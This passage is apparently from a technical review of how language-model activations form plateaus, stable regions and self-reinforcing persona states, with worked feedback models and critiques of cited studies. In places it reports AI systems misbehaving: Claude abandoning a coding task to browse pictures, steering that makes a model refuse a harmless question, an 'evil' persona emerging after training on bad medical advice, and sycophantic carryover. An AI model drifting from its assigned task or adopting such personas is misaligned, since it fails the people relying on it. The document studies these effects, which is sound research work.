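The toy model's many small distortions match what Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025, *Activation plateaus*) found in GPT-2 Large. They moved an activation from one prompt's value to another's and recorded the result at every later layer. Each layer flattened the plateaus and sharpened the boundary a little more. The effect depended mostly on the number of layers between the change and the measurement, although early layers contributed somewhat more than late ones. This is a reason to expect steering at a middle layer to produce softer boundaries than steering near the input.

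To find what causes the plateaus, Shinkle and Heimersheim froze one component at a time, holding its output at its average over the whole path. Freezing the feedforward outputs removed the plateaus completely, while freezing the attention outputs changed little. The plateaus also remained in a version of the model without its usual rescaling step. The feedforward components were especially sensitive at the boundary, where a small change in their input caused a large change in their output. The post illustrates these results with example prompt pairs from one older model, so it is better evidence for how plateaus can form than for how common they are.

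Layers can also cancel changes directly. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that each layer tends to undo part of what the previous one added. When they doubled the previous layer's contribution, the next layer counteracted it more strongly. They also estimated how the next layer responds to small changes in different directions. If the layer adds *λ* times the change, the total change becomes 1 + *λ* times the original. Among the strongest components of the previous layer's output, many had a *λ* near −1, which cancels the change, and others had a *λ* near 0.5, which enlarges it by half. The same layer can therefore shrink some differences and enlarge others.

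Patrawala and colleagues suggest that steering may have to exceed this correction to have an effect, which would add a flat stretch at low strengths, but they didn't test this on steering. The mechanism also can't be necessary for plateaus, because Shinkle and Heimersheim found plateaus in GPT-2, which lacks it.

### Barriers between natural activations

Straight-line paths have a drawback, because their midpoints are often shorter than either end and may be unlike any activation the model normally computes. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, used circles instead. Their circle goes through an activation *x* in the direction of a unit vector *u* at right angles to it. At an angle *θ*, the point on the circle is

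*γ*(*θ*) = ‖*x*‖ (*u* sin *θ* + *x̂* cos *θ*)

where *x̂* is *x* divided by its length. If *x* is (3, 0) and *u* is (0, 1), the point is (3, 0) at 0°, about (2.6, 1.5) at 30° and (0, 3) at 90°. Every point has a length of 3, so only the direction changes.

The researchers passed each point through one or more layers and measured expansion by how far the output moved per small change in angle, which they call the speed. If a turn of one degree moves the output by 0.1 in one place and by 0.5 in another, the layers stretch the second place five times as much. For a surface instead of a circle, they measured how much small areas grow.

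In Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B, activations from ordinary text lay where the speed was low. When a circle passed through two such activations and several layers followed, the speed peaked between them as the layers pushed the two apart.

Artificial activations mostly lacked this barrier, even when they had the same average and the same pattern of variation as natural ones. In a test on 128 pairs, the probability that a randomly chosen natural pair had a higher barrier than a randomly chosen artificial pair was between 0.94 and 0.996, depending on the model and on how the researchers made the artificial pairs. Barriers therefore depend on more than the general area of activation space that the activations occupy. Similarly, *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) found no plateaus around activations assembled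 from features that an interpretability tool had extracted.

Natural and artificial activations did not differ in speed after a single layer, which fits the gradual sharpening in GPT-2. In some experiments, Finlayson and colleagues also removed the preceding text to isolate the feedforward layers. Those results describe how a model processes one token with almost no context, which is very different from processing a token in the middle of a long conversation.

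### Refusal and language

Finlayson and colleagues then looked for regions that correspond to behavior, and their two examples carry very different weight.

The first concerns refusal in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They computed a refusal direction from the average activations on harmful and harmless requests, then mapped the expansion around each token of the model's replies. For "Why is the sky blue?", the activations lay in one low-expansion region, often with a second, shallower one in the refusal direction. For "How do I poison someone?", they lay in the region on the refusal side. Steering only the first token of the reply to the harmless question into that region made the model refuse, and later tokens tended to stay there after the steering stopped. This example used only one request of each kind, so it doesn't show how often such steering works.

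In the second example, the researchers averaged Llama's activations at layer 16 over Wikipedia text in English, Chinese and Greek. Maps along the directions between these averages showed three low-expansion regions, one for each language, with the English region much larger than the others. Adding the difference between the Chinese and English averages to an activation from an English text often made the next token Chinese. Under greedy decoding, activations in the English region produced English tokens and those in the Chinese region produced Chinese tokens. Greedy decoding makes any switch between tokens abrupt, so the informative result is that this switch lined up with the two regions.

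If the regions control the output, a fixed steering strength should sometimes fall short of the target region or overshoot it. Finlayson and colleagues therefore chose the strength separately for each activation, so that it would land at the point of lowest speed in the next region. They compared this with a fixed strength on 10,000 tokens from Wikipedia and 10,000 from general web text, having tuned the fixed strength on 1,000 other Wikipedia tokens. The table gives the shares of next tokens under greedy decoding; the remainder, such as punctuation, belongs to no particular language.

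| Steering strength | Chinese, Wikipedia | Not Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, web | Not Chinese, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 59.2% | 17.2% | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Fixed, tuned | 68.1% | 11.2% | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Chosen to land in the region | 69.1% | 10.6% | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best choice for each token | 79.1% | 4.4% | 82.4% | 3.9% |

The paper's headline figures, both relative changes on web text, are a 19% reduction in non-Chinese tokens (1.6 percentage points) and a 4% increase in Chinese tokens (3.1 points). On Wikipedia, the absolute changes are only 0.6 and 1.0 points. For Chinese tokens on web text, aiming for the region closed about 41% of the gap between the tuned strength and the best possible choice, but on Wikipedia it closed only 9%.

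The gains are statistically significant, and the method set the strengths from the geometry without using the output, which is decent evidence that the regions matter for behavior. But the researchers compared it only with fixed strengths, so another rule for adapting the strength to each token might do as well. The large remaining gap on Wikipedia also means that the lowest-speed point is often not the best choice.

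### Do plateaus show error correction?

Many researchers think models store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. The features' directions then can't all be at right angles, so each active feature adds a little noise to others. A model that computes with such features would need to remove this noise while keeping the features. Plateaus might be a sign of this error correction, because they suppress small changes.

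Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) tested the idea on GPT-2 small in *Interim research report*. When Heimersheim rotated a real activation in a random direction, the output barely changed for about the first 40°. When he started from a random activation, it changed immediately. He acknowledged that this might only show that GPT-2 behaves strangely on unnatural inputs. He later doubted a second finding, that the model is more sensitive to changes toward another real activation than to random ones, because of problems with the baseline.

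Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, devised a more specific test. If a model suppresses noise but lets features through, a change along one feature should leave the plateau sooner than an equally large change split between two features. They rotated activations at an early layer toward either a single direction or a mixture of two. They then recorded the angle at which the median response near the end of the network, taken over 30 short texts, passed a threshold.

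They summarized the results with an exponent *p*. Let *x* and *y* be the parts of the change along the two directions, each as a fraction of the change that leaves the plateau along that direction alone. The edge of the plateau is then the curve

*x*^*p* + *y*^*p* = 1

With *p* = 2 and equally sensitive directions, this curve is a circle, so a mixture leaves the plateau at the same size of change as a single direction. With a larger *p*, the curve bulges outward and a mixture needs a larger change. For an even mixture, the required size is 2^(1/2 − 1/*p*) times that of a single direction. This factor is 1 for *p* = 2, 1.05 for *p* = 2.3 and 1.19 for *p* = 4, and it approaches 1.41 as *p* grows.

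Contrast directions, which are built from contrasting prompts much as persona directions are, had a median *p* of 2.30 over 318 pairs in Gemma-2-9B. They covered concepts such as gender, honesty and refusal, as well as human and programming languages. Directions from two automated methods had medians of 2.16 and 2.19. Three kinds of control directions gave 1.97 to 2.02, including differences between randomly paired activations, which differ from contrast directions only in lacking a shared concept. Rotating the contrast directions toward random ones steadily lowered *p* to 2. Contrast directions also gave values above 2 in five other models and at other layers.

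The effect is consistent but small, since a *p* of 2.3 means an even mixture has to go only about 5% farther. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true *p* is higher and that their measurement is low because their directions match the model's features imperfectly. In a small artificial network whose features they knew, *p* was 3 to 3.4, and it fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when they used moderately inaccurate directions.

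They also suggest that plateaus could reflect a general robustness that models learn in training, with or without error correction. A model that predicts well has to give nearly the same output for trivially different inputs, so some flatness is expected anyway. Alternatively, natural activations may lie on a curved surface, and the model may return small deviations to it without singling out any fixed directions. The researchers also searched for features by maximizing *p*, but in preliminary tests this found directions that didn't otherwise behave like features. The study is therefore good evidence that models treat some directions specially, but it doesn't establish why.

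Gemma-2-9B, the main model in this study, had clear plateaus. The earlier work may have failed to find them in Gemma because of its straight-line method or the particular Gemma model it tested.

### From the next token to a persona

Stable regions can explain sudden changes in a model's next-token predictions, including jumps in the log-odds. If a persona projection tracks activation drift toward a boundary, it could provide a warning before the text changes.

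Tracking the projection could also miss the boundary entirely. The activations (3, 0, 3) and (0, 3, 3) from the earlier example both have a projection of 3, and so does every point on the line between them. If a boundary crosses that line, the output can flip while the projection stays constant. The later layers also combine the activation with information from earlier tokens, so a boundary that researchers locate in one prompt may be somewhere else ten turns later.

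Whether a conversation reaches these boundaries depends on its path. *PersonaManifold* (2026) proposes steering between personas along a curved path, because the midpoints of a straight line may lie in regions where natural activations are rare. A jump on a straight path could then come partly from forcing the model through states it rarely enters. Shinkle and Heimersheim likewise raise the possibility that plateau boundaries are where activations leave the range of the training data. A conversation that drifts through natural activations might cross the same boundary, go around it or change gradually throughout.

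Most of these experiments also work at a much smaller scale than a persona. They change the activation at one token and measure the effect on that token's final activation or prediction, while a persona is a pattern over hundreds of tokens. A switch from "quiet" to "a" is therefore weak evidence about whether a model has taken on another character. *There are walls in language models*, an informal forum post about Gemma 3 27B, gives some evidence for larger units. It used 64 prompts and found separate clusters of activations for types of response such as factual lists and stories. Forcing an activation from one cluster to another flipped the type of response, but sometimes mixed the contents, as with a lighthouse keeper named "Paris". The post describes the clusters as starting points for a response, not as dynamical attractors.

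In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) take the idea furthest by hypothesizing that the space of personas is divided into basins that a model tends to enter and does not easily leave. They name three candidates: the assistant, an "evil" persona and "Aura", a character that claims to be conscious. They call the evidence partial. For the assistant, they point out that the model leaves its usual range only under pressure from the conversation. But graded change predicts the same thing, because a projection would also stay where it is without that pressure. For the evil persona, they cite models whose activations shifted in very similar directions after training on bad medical advice or extreme sports. This supports a shared direction but doesn't show that there is a sharp boundary along it. Neither observation includes a measurement of how later layers stretch the space between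 two personas, like the one Finlayson and colleagues made for languages.

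## How generated text can lock in a choice

A steep response and bistability can look identical while a conversation drifts in one direction. They differ when the conversation reverses, because under bistability, returning to the point where the behavior changed is not enough to change it back. A single pass through the network can't cause bistability on its own, but the text the model has already written can.

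### Memory passes through the text

Suppose a researcher raises the steering strength from 0 to 10 and lowers it again, using the same text throughout. The probability of a persona's answer at a strength of 6 will be the same on the way down as on the way up, even if it changes sharply with strength, because the network receives identical input.

In a conversation, a reply that the model wrote at a steering strength of 10 stays in the context when the strength falls to 6, and it can affect the next reply. Steering can also have a lasting effect outside the text, because chat systems store attention's intermediate results for earlier tokens to save work. If steering was active when the model processed those tokens, the stored results carry its effect even after steering stops. Recomputing the results from the text alone, without steering, removes that stored effect.

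Attention also gives every new token direct access to the original prompt, but this direct influence fades. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) ran small Pythia and Qwen2.5 models on pairs of different prompts followed by the same human-written text, so any remaining difference in the activations had to come from the prompts. Beyond the first layers, this difference shrank roughly as *t*^(−*α*), where *t* is the number of tokens since the prompt and *α* was mostly between 0.55 and 0.7. With *α* = 0.6, making the text 64 times as long leaves about 8% of the difference. Xiang expects a prompt's lasting influence to come mainly through the text it led the model to write. However, the largest model tested had only 1.5 billion parameters. Even a small difference in activations could also matter near a boundary between behaviors.

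Deleting old text should then weaken the memory, and Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, found signs of this. GPT-4o mini continued its own text for 30 steps, and Kaplanski inserted a passage once the text had settled into a recognizable pattern. After a 400-token insertion, 36% of runs left their original pattern and were still outside it at the end when the loop kept only the latest 12,000 characters, compared with about 50% when it kept everything. With full history, 1,500-token insertions raised the share to 75% to 80%, but Kaplanski did not test insertions that long with the 12,000-character limit. Pairs of undisturbed runs from the same prompt also ended in different patterns about 35% of the time, so chance probably accounts for part of these figures.

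### A feedback model

Let *x* be the share of recent text that is in persona B, with the rest in persona A. Suppose that text in persona B makes more of it likely, as the examples in the experiment by Bigelow and colleagues did. A simple model is

*x*(next) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*c* + 8*x*)))

Here *c* stands for everything else that favors persona B, such as steering or the user's requests, and 8 is the strength of the feedback. The text has settled when *x*(next) = *x*, which is called a fixed point. At *c* = −4 there are three fixed points, at about 0.02, 0.5 and 0.98.

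The middle fixed point is unstable. From *x* = 0.45, the next values are 0.40, 0.31, 0.18, 0.07 and 0.03. From 0.55, they are 0.60, 0.69, 0.82, 0.93 and 0.97. Two runs that start with almost the same mixture of text therefore end up in different personas. Each step multiplies a small deviation from a fixed point by the slope of the update, 8*x*(1 − *x*). This slope is 2 at the middle point, so deviations grow, and about 0.17 at the outer points, so they shrink.

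A stable state disappears where the slope reaches 1, at *x* = 0.146 and *x* = 0.854. A fixed point satisfies *c* = log(*x*/(1 − *x*)) − 8*x*, so these values correspond to *c* = −2.93 and *c* = −5.07. Both outer states are stable when *c* is between −5.07 and −2.93. If *c* rises slowly from −6, the text stays in persona A until *c* reaches −2.93, then switches to persona B. If *c* then falls slowly, the text stays in persona B until *c* reaches −5.07, then switches back to persona A.

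For a feedback strength of *g*, the slope is *gx*(1 − *x*), which is at most *g*/4. When *g* is below 4, the slope stays below 1, so each *c* has exactly one fixed point and a slow sweep of *c* up and down retraces a single curve. The table gives the settled value of *x*, with *c* measured from the midpoint of each curve.

| *c* relative to midpoint | No feedback | Feedback of 3 | Feedback of 8, *c* rising | Feedback of 8, *c* falling |
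|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A feedback strength of 3 makes the curve four times as steep at the midpoint as it is without feedback, but creates no second stable state. So evidence that a model's earlier text influences its later text does not by itself establish bistability.

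A gap between the upward and downward curves does not show that there are two stable states if the sweep is fast. With a feedback strength of 3, if *x* has settled at 0.90 and *c* then drops to the midpoint, *x* is 0.77 after one step and 0.52 after ten. If *x* starts at 0.10 instead, it is 0.23 after one step and 0.48 after ten. A researcher who waited only one step would see two curves, although there is only one stable state.

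*Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) gave agents a numerical mood that carried over between turns. The researchers measured hysteresis as the area between the curves of the mood's decline and recovery. The area was zero by construction when no mood carried over, 4.36 with simple persistence and 21.19 with the strongest inertia. A mood that only lags behind events would also produce an area above zero, so these results don't show that two moods were stable under the same conditions.

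The feedback model also leaves out chance. In a sampled conversation, a few unlikely sentences in persona B could push *x* past the unstable middle point, so the two states would last a long time but not forever.

### How strong is the feedback in real conversations?

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) measured how well a behavior in one reply predicts the same behavior in the next. They ran 100 conversations for each combination of three open models and six question sets, which covered refusal, sycophancy and factual errors. Their measure adds the probability that a behavior present in one reply recurs in the next to the probability that an absent behavior stays absent. The sum is 1 if the previous reply makes no difference. It averaged 1.31 and ranged from 1.12 for one set of factual questions to 1.59 for one set of requests that models often refuse.

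On another set of such requests, a refusal followed a refusal 90% of the time, and a non-refusal followed a non-refusal 67% of the time. If each reply depends only on the one before it, a reply's influence persists but fades. It is multiplied by 0.57 (0.90 + 0.67 − 1) each turn, leaving about 6% after five turns.

These probabilities can also be roughly compared with the feedback model. A previous refusal raised the probability of another from 33% to 90%, an increase of 2.9 in the log-odds. Across the six sets, the increase ranged from 0.5 to 2.9, below the threshold of 4 for bistability. This doesn't rule out bistability, because the calculation includes only the effect of the latest reply, and a long run of similar text could have a stronger effect.

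On the other hand, the estimates could be too high. Simhi and colleagues placed similar questions next to each other, and even a model with no memory would tend to treat similar questions alike. The carryover weakened when they shuffled the questions, perhaps because history matters less when the topic changes, or because some of the apparent carryover came from the questions' similarity.

Earlier text seems to influence models more through its meaning than its form. In *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026), researchers used a conversation to press models toward a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, then shuffled the option letters. On the TruthfulQA questions, models chose the same wrong answer under its new letter 54.8% of the time and chose the old letter 22.8% of the time, close to the 22.4% expected by chance. The pattern was the same on MMLU-Pro, where models chose the same wrong answer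 59.8% of the time and the old letter 11.8% of the time, compared with 11.1% expected by chance.

### Critical windows

A few tokens within a single reply can determine which kind of text the model will produce. In *Blink of an eye*, Li, Karan and Chen (2025) call such a stretch a critical window. One of their examples is a demonstration in which Anthropic's Claude stopped writing code and started browsing pictures of Yellowstone.

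To see how a window arises, suppose a model's outputs are an equal mixture of two kinds, A and B. Let *p* be the probability that the text so far belongs to kind B. The probability of the next token is then *p* times its probability under B plus (1 − *p*) times its probability under A. Once the model has drawn a token, Bayes' rule gives

new log-odds of B = old log-odds + log(probability of the token under B / probability under A)

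A token that is equally likely under A and B leaves *p* unchanged, but a token with a probability of 0.9 under B and 0.01 under A adds 4.5 to the log-odds, which raises *p* from 0.50 to 0.99. When a long shared opening is followed by one distinctive word, the window is therefore only one token long.

Weaker evidence takes longer to add up. Li and colleagues model math answers as coming from either a strong solver, whose steps go in the right direction with probability 0.5 + Δ, or a weak one, whose steps do so with probability 0.5 − Δ. For Δ = 0.1, each right step adds log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, to the log-odds of the strong solver, and each wrong step subtracts the same amount. When the strong solver is writing, the log-odds rise by an average of 0.081 per step, so it takes about 36 steps to get from 50% to 95%. With Δ = 0.2 it takes about 9 steps, and with Δ = 0.05 about 147. This number of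 steps, the width of the window, grows as 1/Δ² and doesn't depend on the length of the answer, so the window is a small part of a long enough answer.

Because the model draws its tokens from the mixture, the average of *p* over all possible runs stays at 0.5. But within each run, *p* approaches 0 or 1 if the tokens keep providing evidence, and it seldom reverses. Among runs that have reached *p* = 0.95, the average of 1 − *p* stays at 0.05 from then on, so at most a tenth of them ever return to 0.5. If A and B are personas, *p* is a persona belief in the sense used earlier.

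The log-odds keep a running total of the evidence, so this kind of lock-in doesn't require a second stable state like the one in the feedback model. A user can bring the odds back to even by supplying equally strong evidence for persona A, but a short reminder may not be enough after a long stretch in persona B.

Li and colleagues locate windows by deleting the end of a finished output and letting the model continue from what remains. If the cut comes after the window, the new ending should almost always be the same kind as the original. If it comes before, both kinds should appear in their usual proportions.

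Their theorem makes this precise with the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Consider a narrow group of outputs, such as stories about cats, inside a broader group, such as stories about pets. Suppose that at some cut, the remaining openings of the narrow group are within *ε* of those of the broader group. Suppose also that the broader group's openings are at least 1 − *ε*² away from the openings of all other outputs. The regenerated outputs are then within

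*ε* × (1 + max(1, *W*)/√2)

of the broader group, where *W* is the total probability outside the broader group divided by the probability inside it. For *ε* = 0.05 and *W* = 1, the bound is 0.085. The theorem needs no assumptions about the form of the distributions, but it doesn't guarantee that any cut meets both conditions.

In one test, Llama 3.1 8B filled in blanks with one of two options, such as "Pirate" or "Ninja". The probability of reproducing the original answers jumped exactly at the tokens that identified each choice. The format made this outcome almost certain, so the researchers' tests on reasoning problems are more informative. For 400 questions from each of seven benchmarks, they cut the original answer at several points and regenerated the rest 100 times from each point. They counted the text between two consecutive cuts as a window if the probability of reaching the same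 final answer rose by more than 0.5.

On the MATH benchmark, 42.2% of Llama's answers had a window, as did 30.2% of Phi-3's and 16.6% of Qwen2.5's. Answers with a window were 36 to 46 percentage points less accurate than those without one. The cuts were at fixed fractions of the text, so some commitments that seemed sudden may have developed gradually over many tokens between two cuts.

### What persists when steering stops

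Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, tested whether a switch in behavior outlasts the steering that caused it. Steering along the output direction of a single neuron in Llama 3.1 8B made the model multiply two numbers when the prompt asked it to add them. Steering along that of a single neuron in Qwen3 4B made the model answer English prompts in Chinese. After the steering stopped, the rate of multiplication fell to between 8% and 33%, but the rate of answering in Chinese stayed between 83% and 100%.

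To find out why the language switch persisted, Liu gave Qwen an opening in Chinese without steering. The model continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts, compared with none of 12 after its normal opening. The Chinese text was therefore enough to sustain the switch, without any stored results from steered tokens. The arithmetic switch may have faded because its text is a weaker cue. A sentence in Chinese strongly predicts more Chinese, but the arithmetic prompt still contains a plus sign.

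Liu calls this in-context momentum and rejects the idea that the neuron itself has two stable states, which fits the argument that a pass through the network has no memory of its own. In the control, with the same prompt and no steering, the model kept writing in whichever language the text was already in, Chinese or English. The model and its text together therefore behave in a way that looks much like bistability. Longer continuations would show whether both states last, and researchers would also have to test for hysteresis by changing the conditions gradually in each direction.

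The timing of the language switch, which Liu also cites as evidence against hysteresis, shows that the system is near a threshold but not which kind of threshold it is. At most effective strengths, Chinese appeared at the first token. As the strength fell toward the minimum, the delay grew to 3, 8, 24 and then 96 tokens. Liu reads this as the sign of a continuous transition, but the feedback model has hysteresis and produces the same kind of delay. Starting from *x* = 0.02, the share passes one half after 3 steps at *c* = −2, after 6 at −2.5 and after 26 at −2.9, just above the threshold of −2.93.

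The arithmetic switch never appeared before the eighth token, no matter how strong the steering was, so a researcher who measured only the first token's probabilities would have missed it.

### Attractor states in long conversations

When two copies of a model talk to each other, each reply feeds into the next with no human to interrupt. The best-known result is the "spiritual bliss" state that Anthropic reported in 2025. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) recounts that over 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to near-wordless symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy matches the other's tone and slightly intensifies it. In the feedback model, this corresponds to starting near an unstable point, where small deviations grow.

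Ko and Geiping studied debates of up to 20 turns on 20 controversial topics. A separate program turned each reply into a vector, so the vectors reflect the content and style of the text, not the models' activations. Debates between copies of the same model started in similar places and moved toward an end region typical of that model. The pattern remained when the researchers stopped assigning sides, and repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar regions.

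The paper's score for the distance between end regions is less convincing. It divides the average squared distance between two models' endpoints by the spread of one model's endpoints, and the paper treats values above 1 as a sign of separation. But the average squared distance between two groups always includes the spread of both, so the score exceeds 1 even if the groups coincide. For example, if two groups each have endpoints at −1 and 1, each has a spread of 1 and the average squared distance between them is 2, so the score is 2. Four of the eight models scored below that. The plotted paths and the repeated runs are better evidence for distinct end regions.

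When different models debated each other, their endpoints were on average 23.6% closer together than when each model debated itself. The influence was often uneven. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved about 27% of the way toward its partners' usual end regions, while GPT-4.1 nano moved about 67%.

An attractor is a state that many starting points lead to, and a model with only one attractor isn't bistable. These debates mostly show each model ending up in one region. Evidence of bistability would require the same model, given the same instructions, to settle in two different regions depending on how the conversation began.

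### Bifurcations under continuous feedback

The clearest case of two stable states in a language model comes from an artificial setup. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026), the model's next input is the average of all tokens' input vectors, weighted by its next-token probabilities, rather than the vector of a single chosen token. If two tokens have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) and probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, Jones's loop feeds back (0.6, 0.4), while ordinary generation feeds back one of the two vectors.

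The loop also replaces this vector at every step, so the context is always a fixed prompt plus one vector. Because the loop involves no random draws and the text doesn't grow, it is a fixed rule that turns one vector into the next, like the feedback model but with hundreds of dimensions.

A bifurcation is a change in the number or type of long-run states as a setting varies. For example, the feedback model loses a stable state at *c* = −2.93. Jones varied the temperature and the steering strength and found many bifurcations. At some settings the loop settled into a repeating sequence of likely tokens, and at others it was chaotic, so tiny differences grew. Most of the detailed work used Qwen2.5 0.5B, but chaos and repetition also appeared in models with up to 72 billion parameters.

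Jones searched for coexisting states by starting the loop from different vectors and following each state as the settings changed. On a grid of 49,152 combinations of temperature and steering, two families of repeating loops coexisted at 9,675 (about 20%). There, the starting vector determined which family appeared. For one setting, Jones also proved, using rigorous bounds on rounding error, that two different repeating loops exist and that each attracts nearby states.

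Jones also predicted how long the loop stays near a repeating pattern that has just ceased to exist. This corresponds to the 26-step delay in the feedback model. The predictions were within one cycle of the measured time in 42 of 48 cases.

Jones shows that a trained network can have several stable states when its output feeds back into its input. But these states are short repeating fragments of text, not personas, and Jones notes that ordinary sampled generation with a growing context is a different system. Sampling adds randomness at every token, and the growing context keeps earlier text that Jones's loop discards.

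## How averaging over distinct personas looks like gradual drift

If each conversation locks into one persona or another, no single conversation drifts, but the average over many of them still can. Suppose a share *w* of conversations is in persona B, with an average projection of *μ*₁, and the rest are in persona A, with an average of *μ*₀. The average over all of them is

(1 − *w*)*μ*₀ + *wμ*₁

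If the two personas stay as they are and only *w* rises, this average moves in a straight line from *μ*₀ to *μ*₁. The spread does something else. If the projections within each persona have a variance of *σ*², the variance over all conversations is

*σ*² + *w*(1 − *w*)(*μ*₁ − *μ*₀)²

The second term comes from the gap between the personas. It is zero when every conversation is in the same persona and largest when the conversations are evenly split between personas.

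### One hundred sudden switches

Suppose 100 conversations start at a projection of +1 and each jumps once to −1, five at each of 20 turns. After turn *t*, 5*t* conversations have jumped, so the average is 1 − *t*/10. The average falls in a straight line, although no conversation ever has a projection between +1 and −1. At turn 10, 50 conversations are at +1 and 50 at −1, so the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1.

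If the change were gradual, every conversation would instead move from +1 to −1 along that line. With random noise scattering the conversations around it, the averages would be the same as before, but the standard deviation would stay constant, for example at 0.2, at every turn.

| Turn | Conversations that have jumped | Average in both cases | Standard deviation, sudden jumps | The same with noise of 0.2 | Standard deviation, graded change |
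|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.20 |
| 15 | 75 | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 100 | −1.0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Error bars can conceal this difference. Many plots show the standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of conversations. It measures only how precisely the researchers know the average. For the sudden jumps with noise, the standard error at turn 10 is 0.10, so the plot shows a narrow band around zero even though almost none of the conversations are near zero.

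A large standard deviation doesn't prove that conversations jump, because gradual drift at different speeds could also produce one. If the projections at turn 10 were spread evenly between −1 and +1, the standard deviation would be 0.58. Noise can also hide the two groups. Two equally large, bell-shaped groups form separate peaks in a histogram only if their averages are more than two standard deviations apart, so in this example noise with a standard deviation above 1 would merge them.

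The shape of the average depends on when the conversations jump. If each conversation that hasn't yet jumped has a 10% chance of jumping at every turn, the average falls quickly at first, to 0.18 after five turns, and then more slowly, to −0.30 after ten and −0.76 after twenty. If most conversations jump near turn 10, the average is S-shaped, like a steep response, but its steepness reflects how close together the jumps occur. Neuroscientists have argued over the same problem in averaged recordings of neurons.

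### Training runs that succeed or fail

The effect of averaging is easiest to see in real data when researchers can do hundreds of runs and look at each one. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on addition from hundreds of random seeds, which fix a network's starting weights and the order of its data. They trained on problems up to length 35 and tested on problems of length 40.

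At many model sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, those that had learned to add longer numbers and those that had not. As the models grew, the most common accuracy jumped at a certain size, while the average accuracy rose more smoothly. The share of runs with an accuracy above 20% and the average accuracy of those runs also rose, mostly gradually. In the notation above, both *w* and *μ*₁ increased. For example, if failed runs score 0, the average is *w* × *μ*₁. When *w* rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and *μ*₁ from 0.5 to 0.7, the average rises from 0.10 to 0.28. If only *w* changed, it would rise to 0.20.

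Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-0.5B. They replaced parts of its last layers with random weights, then trained it further on a mix of news text and multiple-choice questions, with 80 random restarts for each mix. With 5% questions, most runs scored near zero because they couldn't answer in the right format. With 10%, the runs split into two clusters, one still near zero and the other scoring at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. When questions made up more than 20% of the mix, all 80 runs scored around 25% or higher.

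The clusters remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error, so they didn't come from pass-or-fail scoring. Not all of the change was gradual, since in the addition task the successful cluster appeared abruptly once models had three layers or two attention heads, well before most runs succeeded. Because these runs differ in a skill rather than a persona, they show how a mixture behaves but not whether personas form one.

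### Where averaging enters

Plotting each conversation separately removes only one of the averages in a typical drift study.

| Average over | What it can hide |
|---|---|
| Tokens in a turn | A switch in the middle of a reply |
| Samples from one prompt | Two kinds of reply to identical input |
| Prompts | Prompts that switch at different steering strengths, or not at all |
| Conversations | Jumps at different turns |
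| Training seeds | Trained models that each have or lack the behavior |

Averaging over tokens can produce a linear decline even within one conversation. Suppose each token's projection is +1 in one persona and −1 in another, and each 200-token reply starts in the first persona and ends in the second. If the switch comes after token 160 in one reply, then after tokens 120, 80 and 40 in the next three, the turn averages are 0.6, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.6. A late switch is realistic, since Liu's steered model sometimes wrote 96 tokens before changing to Chinese.

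The average also depends on whose tokens it includes. Beckmann and Butlin replayed a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B comes to claim consciousness, and intervened only while the model wrote its replies to keep its projection on the Assistant Axis from falling. This barely changed the projections on the user's tokens. They interpret this to mean that on user tokens, the axis describes the user. If so, an average over both sides could drift even when neither side's projections change. For example, if assistant tokens stay at +1 and user tokens at −1, the average falls from 0.6 to −0.2 as the user's share of the tokens grows from 20% to 60%.

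A second experiment by Beckmann and Butlin illustrates averaging over samples and prompts. They prefilled Qwen with a similar conversation, then edited the stored attention results of its earlier replies to move them toward the Assistant. When asked "who are you?", the model answered as a ghost in the machine in all ten samples before the edit and as a language model in all ten afterward. On 12 other questions with ten samples each, a judge scored the replies from 0 (the assistant) to 9 (the conscious character), and the average fell from 5.5 to 2.1 after the edit. An average of 5.5 could mean that every reply was a moderate blend, or that 61% scored 9 and the rest 0. The answers to "who are you?" suggest the second explanation, but that question leaves little room for a blended answer.

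### The persona selection model

In February 2026, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set out the persona selection model, the fullest argument that language models have the stock of characters a persona mixture requires. They build on earlier work and don't claim the basic idea is original.

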